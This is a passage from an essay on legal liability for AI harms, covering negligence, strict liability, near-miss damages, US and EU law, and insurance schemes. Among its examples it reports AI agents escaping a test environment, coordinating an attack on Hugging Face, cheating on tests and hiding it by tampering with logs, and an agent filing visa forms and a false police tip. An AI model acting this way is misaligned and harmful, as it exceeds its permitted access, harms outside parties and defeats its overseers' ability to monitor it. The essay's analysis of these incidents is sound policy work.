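A court could in principle find that running the fourth test was negligent, but it would have to know what every test was worth to the developer. In practice, courts therefore judge how carefully someone did something and rarely whether they should have done it so often. This gap matters for AI, where the number of agents to run, or whether to train a more dangerous model at all, may affect the risk more than any single precaution. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had launched about 10,000 of them in a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Senate testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Under negligence law, a court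 would ask whether OpenAI had secured the test environment reasonably well. Strict liability would also have given OpenAI a reason to consider whether it needed 10,000 agents.

Strict liability can also deter worthwhile projects when a developer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. Shavell also pointed out that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their own risky activities. This hardly matters for people who catch an engineered virus, but it matters more for a company with weak computer security, though courts can reduce the award to a victim who was careless.

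### What an American victim must prove

A negligence plaintiff has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her a loss of a kind the law compensates. Courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, so if an AI agent shut down a bank, a shop that lost a week's sales because its customers couldn't pay might recover nothing.

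She could instead sue under product liability, which lawyers often call strict. But she would still have to show that the product was defective, usually because a safer design was feasible or the warnings were inadequate. Deciding whether a safer design was feasible involves much the same question as a negligence case. American courts also have not resolved whether an AI model is a product. In Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida let product claims about the app's design go ahead in 2025, but the company settled before trial.

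American law imposes true strict liability for what courts call abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A judge decides which activities qualify. If training or deploying frontier models qualified, a victim would have to prove only that the activity caused her injury and that the injury was the kind that makes the activity dangerous.

Criminal law is poorly suited to AI agents. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. If an agent breaks into a computer without being told to, prosecutors may find no person with the necessary intent. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, says an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This gap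 complicates the Trump administration's position. Eastland reports that Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules, and that Trump wants the Justice Department to step in when models get out of hand.

Since January 2026, California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim.

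### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product; the 1985 directive it replaces left this unclear. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can ask the court to presume it.

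The directive still imposes narrower liability than the rule for tigers. A product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Unless national law provides otherwise, a company also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers may rely on that defence often, since they say openly that they don't fully understand their models. Companies cannot claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it. People can claim only for death, injury, and damage to property or data outside their business.

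Claims outside the directive depend on each country's own law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a developer's carelessness had caused what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

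### Weil's proposal

No court could award damages after an extinction, so Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers pay for the risk of catastrophe when something smaller goes wrong.

Weil's plan begins with strict liability. Courts would treat the training and deployment of advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, so developers would pay for ordinary harm whether or not they had been careful. In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he considers a model that one company builds, another adapts and a third sells. A victim could sue all three. Any company whose own step was abnormally dangerous would be strictly liable, and the others would be liable only if they had been negligent. In most states the victim could collect the whole award from whichever liable company had the money, and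 that company could then seek contributions from the other liable companies.

That still leaves what Weil calls "practically non-compensable" harm: extinction, any disaster that stops the courts from working, and losses too large for a company or its insurers to pay, such as a million deaths. For these he proposes punitive damages, which courts normally use to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would apply them to near misses, where an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more. The developer would pay for the danger it created even though that danger did not materialise.

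#### The arithmetic

Weil imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the possible million deaths amount to an expected loss of $1 billion, and the possible extinction to an expected loss of $82 billion. Suppose, in round numbers, that deploying a system creates $100 billion of expected uninsurable harm and that it will probably cause 20 near misses. Then:

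**Extra damages per near miss = $100 billion ÷ 20 = $5 billion**

The developer would owe this on top of compensation for whatever harm the near miss did.

The earlier example based on Shavell's model shows the effect. In it, a $10 trillion disaster had a 1 per cent chance of happening without precautions. Its expected cost was also $100 billion, yet a company worth $1 trillion spent nothing to prevent it. Suppose precautions make near misses rarer at the same rate as the disaster. The first $1 billion of spending lowers the expected number of near misses from 20 to about 18.1, which saves the company $9.5 billion in expected damages, the same amount it saves society. The company therefore spends $23 billion, the best amount for society. At that level of spending, it expects two near misses and $10 billion of extra damages.

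The company also drops the project that would have earned it $20 billion while costing society $33 billion, because the project now costs the company $33 billion too. So the extra damages affect how much of the activity it undertakes as well as how carefully, and they do so without anyone having to collect money after the disaster. (If the company also counted the $1 trillion it would lose in the disaster itself, it would spend about $1 billion too much. Charging only for the harm it couldn't pay would correct that.)

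#### Weighting by overlap

In that example, whatever prevents a near miss also prevents the catastrophe. Real precautions against one don't prevent the other as reliably, so Weil would adjust the damages. He asks how much a developer with a strong incentive to prevent the particular incident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk by preventing it. The greater that reduction, the larger the share of the $100 billion the developer should pay for the incident.

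Suppose that five of the 20 expected near misses are agents escaping from tests and the other 15 are chatbots giving dangerous medical advice. Better containment would help a lot to prevent a catastrophe, so each escape gets a weight of 0.8. Better medical advice would help little, so each of those cases gets 0.1. The weights add up to 5.5, so each unit of weight corresponds to $100 billion divided by 5.5, or about $18.2 billion. An escape then adds $14.5 billion in damages, and a case of bad advice adds $1.8 billion. The total is still $100 billion, but the developer now has eight times as much reason to prevent an escape as to prevent a case of bad advice.

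Someone also has to decide how large a harm must be to count as uninsurable. Weil says that insurance policies currently cover up to around $10 billion, although his paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would set a low threshold at first and let a developer raise the threshold by showing that it could insure more.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI reported that its own agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated. Its president, Chris Painter, told the Senate that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that around 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had also found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days hiding the cheating, partly by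 trying to interfere with the logs.

The incident closely fits Weil's idea of a near miss. It did limited harm, but people fear agents escaping, coordinating and hiding their actions, as these did, on a larger scale. Stronger containment and monitoring would guard against both small and large incidents of this kind.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, although Hugging Face was the obvious victim. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." On 29 September, LASST asked a California court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. It did not ask for damages, Liu reports, so OpenAI could lose the case without owing anything for the breach. OpenAI calls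 the lawsuit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious.

LASST's complaint against OpenAI relies on California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" enters a computer system or causes someone else to enter it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how LASST combines this law with the new ban on blaming an autonomous AI. LASST may find "knowingly" the hardest element to prove. OpenAI can't argue that the agents acted alone, but it could still argue that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. That allegation would matter even more in a claim for punitive damages, which under present law generally require malice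 or recklessness.

If Hugging Face sued, it could claim compensation under the same California law, including the cost of checking what the agents had changed. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the compensation were $10 million, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $90 million, whereas the $5 billion in Weil's scheme would be 500 times the compensation.

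One precedent supports Weil. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million although actual losses were only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But the Court said in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that it had meant potential harm to the plaintiff, and that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all the harm in Weil's calculation would fall on such people. A statute could remove the requirement of recklessness, but it couldn't override these constitutional limits. Congress might do better to impose a fine payable to the government. That would avoid giving Hugging Face a $5 billion windfall, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

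### Anthropic's visa forms and police tip

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 raise a different difficulty. Kahn reports that one of the company's internal research agents tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Officials never processed the applications because the agent left some fields blank, and the police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic seems to have found the incidents only when it searched old logs, and it told the governments involved months after the events.

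Almost nobody was harmed, so there is almost nothing to compensate, and even damages of nine times the harm would not worry a company worth more than $1 trillion. Yet the agent contacted the police and its developer did not notice for months, which suggests poor monitoring. This agent was not a frontier model, and poor monitoring could matter a great deal with a more capable one. Damages can penalize a near miss only if someone is hurt enough to sue.

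Charging damages for near misses also requires a definition of a near miss. If every unwanted email from an agent counts, a developer might expect 2,000 near misses instead of 20, and damages for each would be $50 million instead of $5 billion. The developer's total bill would be the same, but courts would have to handle 2,000 cases, most brought by people with trivial losses. Counting only serious incidents keeps the number of cases manageable, but the developer would then pay nothing for the small failures it could have learned from with the least harm.

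### Bills before Congress

At the Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley summed up his case as "if you break it, you pay for it," which describes strict liability. But the AI Agent Accountability Act, the bill he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the next day, is closer to negligence. According to the Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against developers and operators.

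Such a law would deal with the problem of intent, because prosecutors would no longer have to find a person who wanted the break-in. But it would not make developers consider how many agents to run, since a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing however many it launched. Hawley had first spoken of "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness would have been even harder to prove.

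The CLAIM Act, drafted by Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, goes further. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports, and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says it would make it easier for third parties to sue. At the Senate hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recommended a middle course, with strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. His proposal would not cover the Hugging Face breach unless a court counted a platform that hosts AI models as critical infrastructure.

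Other proposals rely on product law or regulation. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes the AI LEAD Act, which would establish that AI systems are products. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) covers a draft of the Trump America AI Act. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Trahan's office, explains the Great American AI Act, which would have regulators enforce safety plans. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports a plan to let the government shut down dangerous models.

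| Proposal | What it would require of a developer | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Pay for harm from defective design or inadequate warnings | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Take care to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Follow a published safety plan, accept audits and report incidents | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
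| AI Kill Switch Act | Be able to shut models down, and do so when ordered | Bill text unveiled, July 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place | Announced, 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Pay for harm even after taking reasonable care | Draft, 7 October 2026 |

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the Hawley–Murphy bill as already introduced, while Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, only announces it. The difference may soon not matter, because the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Hawley's party is also divided, with most of the other Republicans at his hearing more worried about falling behind China.

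### If the catastrophe comes without a warning

Weil's mechanism cannot work if a system causes no near misses before it causes a disaster. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that developers would have too little incentive to reduce the danger where warning shots are unlikely.

The mechanism fails when a near miss is so unlikely that the developer couldn't pay the damages required. If a system creates $100 billion of expected uninsurable harm but has only a 2 per cent chance of causing a near miss, the extra damages would have to be $5 trillion, which no developer could pay. A company worth $1.75 trillion could in theory pay the extra damages in full if the chance of a near miss was at least 6 per cent. If the company had to insure them with a $10 billion policy, the system would have to cause ten near misses on average for the damages to match the expected harm.

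Near misses occurred in 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the Senate, "These are our warning shots." But they came from agents that got caught. A more capable agent might hide its behaviour until nobody could stop it, so near misses would become rarer as the danger grew. The first virus that someone makes with an AI model's help might also cause a catastrophe. For dangers like these, a government has to act beforehand or make developers pay for the risk whether or not anything has gone wrong.

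### Hiding the warnings

A developer that must pay $5 billion for each near miss has a reason to hide near misses as well as prevent them. Suppose the company in the example can spend $1 billion on secrecy, which hides nine out of ten near misses and leaves the disaster just as likely. It would then expect to pay for two near misses instead of 20, and its expected damages would fall to $10 billion. After that, the first $1 billion spent on precautions would save it only $0.95 billion. So it buys the secrecy and spends nothing on precautions, at a total expected cost of $11 billion instead of $33 billion.

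Courts could offset the incentive to hide near misses by raising the damages for hidden ones. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argue that if an injurer has only a one in ten chance of having to pay, courts should multiply the damages by ten. A company that would owe $5 billion for a near miss it reported would then owe $50 billion for one it was caught hiding, so secrecy would save it nothing on average. Courts could also reduce the damages when a developer reports an incident promptly. Neither remedy works if a company avoids finding out about its near misses. Anthropic discovered the visa applications because it had kept logs and later read them. A company might stop keeping logs if reading them could cost it $5 billion.

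The law would therefore have to require records and reports as well as damages. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", though Eastland notes that it specified no consequences. The Great American AI Act would make such reporting a legal duty.

### Whether a jury can price extinction

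A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and Weil expects both sides to call experts who disagree. In the AXRP interview, he says the jury would only have to decide what the developer should have thought the risk was when it deployed the system, not the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The way the system failed is evidence about that, but jurors must not assume that the failure was obvious beforehand.

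He also thinks individual verdicts can be wrong without weakening the incentive. If half of all juries awarded nothing and the other half awarded $10 billion, a developer would still expect to pay $5 billion for each near miss. The incentive weakens only when an award exceeds what the developer can pay. If one jury in a thousand awarded $5 trillion and the rest awarded nothing, a company worth $1.75 trillion would expect to pay only $1.75 billion rather than $5 billion.

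Juries that all err in the same direction are a worse problem. If every jury put the damages at a tenth of the right amount, the company in the example would go back to spending nothing on precautions, and society's total cost would be $100 billion instead of $33 billion. If every jury set them ten times too high, the company would spend $46 billion on precautions and the total would be about $47 billion. Overestimating is much less costly than underestimating in this example, as long as the company continues the project. But with damages set that high, the company would expect to pay about $56 billion in precautions and damages, and might abandon a project worth $40 billion that society should want.

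Taleb and Sandis would probably dislike Weil's formula, because it requires estimating tail risk, which their rule of thumb was meant to avoid. Weil's best defence is that a court that awards only compensation is also relying on an estimate, since it in effect treats the risk of a catastrophe as zero.

### Developers who give their models away

Strict liability would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. These developers can't watch what users do or switch the model off, and they may earn nothing from most users. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. It might also lead AI companies to enter their customers' businesses, presumably because a developer that must pay for harm its customers cause with its models would rather run the models itself.

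In Shavell's terms, a developer shouldn't release a model that does more expected harm than good even when the developer is careful, and strict liability gives it a reason not to. But much of an open model's value goes to people who never pay for it, so strict liability might also lead a developer to withdraw a model that does far more good than harm. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and add transparency. The same report describes how the security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about biological weapons.

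The new European directive exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside commercial activity. A similar exemption in a strict liability law would protect hobbyists and academics with little risk, as long as it did not cover the most capable models. Without that limit, a frontier developer could escape liability by giving away its most dangerous model.

An American victim could sue a foreign developer such as Moonshot AI, but as Weil points out in *The limits of liability*, she may struggle to collect from a company with few assets in her country. Strict liability might therefore drive American open-weight developers out of the market while their Chinese rivals stay in it. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments, but a government that wants its companies to win the AI race has little reason to sign one.

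### Regulation before the harm

Shavell compared lawsuits with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He thought lawsuits work better when the people creating a risk understand it better than a regulator does. Lawsuits also cost less to run, because courts act only after something has gone wrong. Regulation works better when the harm could exceed what the injurer can pay, or when victims are unlikely to sue.

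There are strong arguments both for and against relying on liability for AI. Weil argues that nobody in government knows which steps would make a frontier model safe, and that liability leaves developers, who have most of the expertise, to work it out. He wants them to be "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world". A developer that saw even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction might then wait six months for better safety tools, even though no existing rule would require it to. But extinction is the extreme case of a harm that exceeds the injurer's assets, and the Anthropic incidents show how easily a failure can happen without anyone suing.

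Damages for near misses reduce the problem of payment but don't remove it, so the case for regulation is strongest for dangers that give little warning. A regulator can order a test before release or stop a training run, whereas a court has to wait for an injury. Regulators can also require precautions whose value they can't put in dollars. But they may choose the wrong precautions or fall under the influence of the industry they supervise, and rules written for current models may not cover the problems of later ones.

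Some problems need tools other than lawsuits and safety rules. Weil notes that safety research benefits every developer, including those that didn't pay for it, so companies will do too little of it unless someone subsidises it. Damages would also do little to restrain a government that ran its own AI project, since governments are often immune from lawsuits and their officials don't pay the damages themselves.

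Regulation and liability can support each other as long as regulation doesn't displace liability. Incident reports and audits would give courts the evidence they need to recognise a near miss. But American judges sometimes read a federal safety law as displacing lawsuits under state law, even where Congress didn't say so. A developer that followed every federal rule might then owe nothing for a danger that the rules' drafters never considered. Weil would prevent that with a savings clause, a sentence in the statute that preserves the right to sue. Barnes & Thornburg find a general savings clause in the Trump America AI Act, although the draft would override some state AI rules.

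## Compulsory insurance and shared funds

Governments often make people who do dangerous things insure against the harm they may do to others. Massachusetts required this of car owners in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. A similar rule for AI would make developers pay every year for the risk of a disaster, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

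The premium makes a company pay now for a possible future loss. An employee who has sold her shares loses nothing if her company fails in five years, but if the premium doubles because her team skipped some tests, the team has less to spend now. The insurer will have to pay if something goes wrong, so it has a reason to inspect the company, and it can refuse cover until the company fixes the problems inspectors find.

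Insurance must cover more than a company's assets to restore the incentive that limited assets remove. A company worth $1 trillion already stands to lose the first $1 trillion of any damages. A $10 billion policy would guarantee victims some money, but it wouldn't increase the amount the company could lose.

In the example based on Shavell's model, a company worth $1.75 trillion might cause a $10 trillion disaster. If an insurer could cover the whole loss and charged exactly the expected cost, the premium without precautions would be $100 billion. Precautions would then save the company as much as they save society, so it would spend $23 billion on them, the best amount for society, and the premium would fall to $10 billion.

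### What insurers can see

Shavell showed in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) that compulsory insurance encourages companies to take precautions only if insurers can observe how careful each company is and set its premium accordingly. If they can't, a company pays the same premium whatever it does, and because the policy covers all the damages, precautions save it no money.

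| Insurance for the $1.75 trillion company | Spending on precautions | Chance of disaster | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.6 billion | 0.57% | None |
| Full cover, and the insurer can see the precautions | $23 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| Full cover, but the insurer can't see them | None | 1% | $100 billion |

If the insurer can't see this company's precautions, the company will therefore be less careful than it would be without insurance. This is moral hazard, although the victims would at least be paid. The $100 billion premium would also stop a project worth $40 billion to the company. Society should want that project, because it costs only $33 billion with proper precautions.

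Insurers usually limit moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the customer. If the company had to pay the first $1.75 trillion and the insurer covered only the rest, the company would again spend $5.6 billion on precautions. Compared with having no insurance, victims would be better off, but the disaster would be just as likely.

Some insurers have been good at promoting safety. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments still turn its model codes into law. Car insurers pay for crash tests that have shaped the design of cars for decades. Cyber insurers have a much worse record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, which CSIS summarises, that these insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions about security and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped to finance the attackers.

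AI insurance looks more like cyber insurance so far. Respondents to a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market said insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI. Frontier models are even harder to judge when developers restrict access to them. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers were pricing uncertainty rather than risk. An insurer could learn far more from outside evaluators with the access that Amodei promised them in September than from a questionnaire, if Anthropic let the evaluators share their findings.

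### How American nuclear insurance works

The best-developed example of compulsory cover for catastrophes is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power on their own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the law puts all liability to the public on the reactor's operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Lawyers call this channelling. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue or prove that anyone was careless.

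Compensation then comes from three places, in this order:

| Who pays | How much |
|---|---|
| Private insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| The operators of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares per reactor | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| The same operators, through a 5% surcharge | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $0.75 billion |

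The total is about $16.3 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond it. Congress would decide whether to pay the rest, and the law doesn't specify a source for that money. Operators have to contribute at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so victims of the worst accidents could wait almost seven years for the full amount.

Operators pay for the private insurance in advance. The average premium was about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They pay into the shared fund only after an accident, and they have never had to. The most expensive accident so far, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

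The shared fund makes every operator pay for a large accident at any reactor. Suppose an accident costs $10 billion. The insurers pay $500 million, and the operators pay the remaining $9.5 billion, which comes to $100 million for each reactor in the country. The operator that caused the accident pays no more per reactor than a careful operator does, so the fund gives it little reason to take care. The prospect of losing its reactor is a much stronger reason. But the fund does give every operator a stake in how careful the others are, because another operator's carelessness could cost it $100 million per reactor.

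American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded for that purpose months after Three Mile Island. It isn't clear how much the shared fund motivated them, because they also feared that another accident would turn the public and the regulator against the whole industry.

#### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability cap a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against the largest accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. American operators would have owed at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident. Heyes (2002), in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, argues that private investors will reliably choose good projects if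 they face the full consequences. On that view, a cap may lead them to build plants that aren't worth the risk.

Supporters reply that the law gives victims money they might otherwise wait years for, or never get, at little cost to taxpayers. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office accepted that the cap was a subsidy and measured it as the difference in premium between full cover and cover up to the cap. It estimated that the subsidy was probably worth less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new plant.

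That figure is hard to reconcile with the industry's view that it can't build new reactors without the cap, since operators should be able to manage without a subsidy worth so little. The most likely explanation is that investors fear ruin far more than its average cost would justify. In that case, the cap strongly affects whether anyone builds a reactor, even though it costs the public little on average.

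#### What would change for AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called for governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, following the model used for nuclear power. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered insurance scheme but wait for better data before starting it. CSIS cites an industry outline in which private companies would bear roughly the first $500 million of losses, an industry fund would hold a few tens of billions, and the federal government would back both.

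Reactors are easier to insure than AI models because everyone knows where they are, and an accident at one doesn't cause accidents at the others. A flaw in a popular AI model could hurt thousands of its users' customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million claim this year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million and has less than a 0.2 per cent chance of owing more than $200 million. If all 1,000 businesses rely on the same model and fail together, the insurer still expects to pay $100 million, but it has a 1 per cent chance of owing $10 billion.

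Copying the nuclear cap would also be a mistake. A company worth $1.75 trillion could pay more than a hundred times what the entire American nuclear industry would owe for an accident. Capping the company's liability at $16 billion would leave it with much less to lose than it has now, and in the example its spending on precautions would fall from $5.6 billion to nothing.

### A fee for each training run

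*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly. Anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk. The government would compensate victims if a disaster followed. Trout wants developers to be the only ones liable for such disasters, as operators are for nuclear accidents, because he thinks they can prevent them most cheaply. A company that used the model recklessly would therefore not be liable for a disaster it caused.

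Trout faults the nuclear scheme for crude pricing. The government used to charge reactor operators a fee for its own guarantee, set at a fixed amount per unit of a plant's maximum power output. Operators could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant, so it did not reward any other precaution.

To price risk better, Trout would have the government survey experts every year, including the developers themselves. He would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether a training run has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a particular disaster. Respondents predict on average that 15 per cent will answer yes, but 30 per cent do. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

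- "Yes" earns ln(30/15), or 0.69.
- "No" earns ln(70/85), or −0.19.

The method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will expect that answer to be more common than other people predict. But the method works only if respondents expect most others to be honest too.

A developer has a reason to understate the risk, since it pays the fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and making sure that most respondents are independent experts. A developer could still exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models to raise their fees. Trout would fine developers for colluding and reward whistleblowers.

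The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more to those with many backers. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers each give $1 million, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $25 million, so the government adds $20 million. If one developer alone gives $5 million, the government adds nothing. This encourages developers to pay for research that helps all of them.

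Trout prefers his fee to Weil's damages for near misses, partly because a developer would know in advance what it owed and which risks to reduce. But he recommends tying the fee to computing power, and his sample survey question covers only the likelihood of disaster from a model trained with a given amount. If the experts considered nothing else, a developer could cut its fee only by training a smaller model, which is the fault Trout finds in the nuclear scheme. For the fee to show developers which risks to reduce, the survey would have to cover each developer's precautions, and the experts would have to be able to inspect them.

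### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making a failed developer's rivals pay whatever it can't. The idea comes from the state funds that pay an insolvent insurer's customers with money from other insurers. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, and a formula would estimate each company's risk from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

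Suppose five developers are each worth $1.75 trillion and one of them causes a $10 trillion disaster. If all five pay everything they have, the victims receive $8.75 trillion instead of the $1.75 trillion that the responsible company could pay alone. That company loses no more than it would have without the others' contributions, so left to itself it would still spend $5.6 billion on precautions. If its rivals could make it take precautions for the sake of all five companies, it would spend about $22 billion, close to the $23 billion that society would want.

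Nearly everything therefore depends on whether rivals can influence one another. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits and share tools for controlling AI. They could also insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and offer better cover to members with higher standards. Rivals understand the technology better than most regulators and can respond faster. But they would need access to one another's secrets to check on one another, and a company that is ahead may refuse to share them.

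Friedman suggests exempting these safety agreements from antitrust law, which would also make it easier for established companies to keep out new ones. They would have some good reason to do so, because a start-up with $100 million could cause a disaster and leave its larger rivals to pay for almost all of the damage. But outsiders might struggle to tell whether an agreement was protecting the public from a reckless newcomer or established companies from a better product.

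One weakness of the formula is that computing power and revenue measure how big a developer is, not how careful it is, so a large company with excellent precautions could owe more than a small one with none. Friedman also accepts that the scheme can't work unless courts hold developers liable.

Moral hazard is less of a problem than it might seem, as long as the company at fault must spend everything it has before anyone else pays. Friedman isn't sure that this requirement is always wise, because a bankrupt developer's staff and models might end up with someone less scrupulous. He suggests treating any earlier payment by its rivals as a loan that the company would have to repay.

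### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI:

1. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a fee every year, called a coupon.
3. If a disaster defined in the contract happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage.
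4. If no such disaster happens before the bond expires, the investors get their money back.

The money is set aside before the disaster, so victims don't have to collect it from a company that may be bankrupt. The contract could require a court judgment before the entity pays out, which would be accurate but slow. Payment could instead depend on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power. That would be quick, but the entity might pay out for a harmless event, or not pay out for a real catastrophe that doesn't meet the definition.

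An article in AI Frontiers estimates that investors in the bonds would lose 2 per cent of their money a year on average and would want a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent, because nobody knows the true odds. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide about $350–500 million of cover. The article suggests that this could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

Developers that scored better on an independent index of precautions would pay lower coupons, but the discount would be too small to influence them much. Cutting a developer's coupon from 14 to 10 per cent would save it $4 million a year on $100 million of cover, or $200 million a year on $5 billion. In the earlier example of two rivals racing to release similar systems, skipping a month of tests was worth $100 billion.

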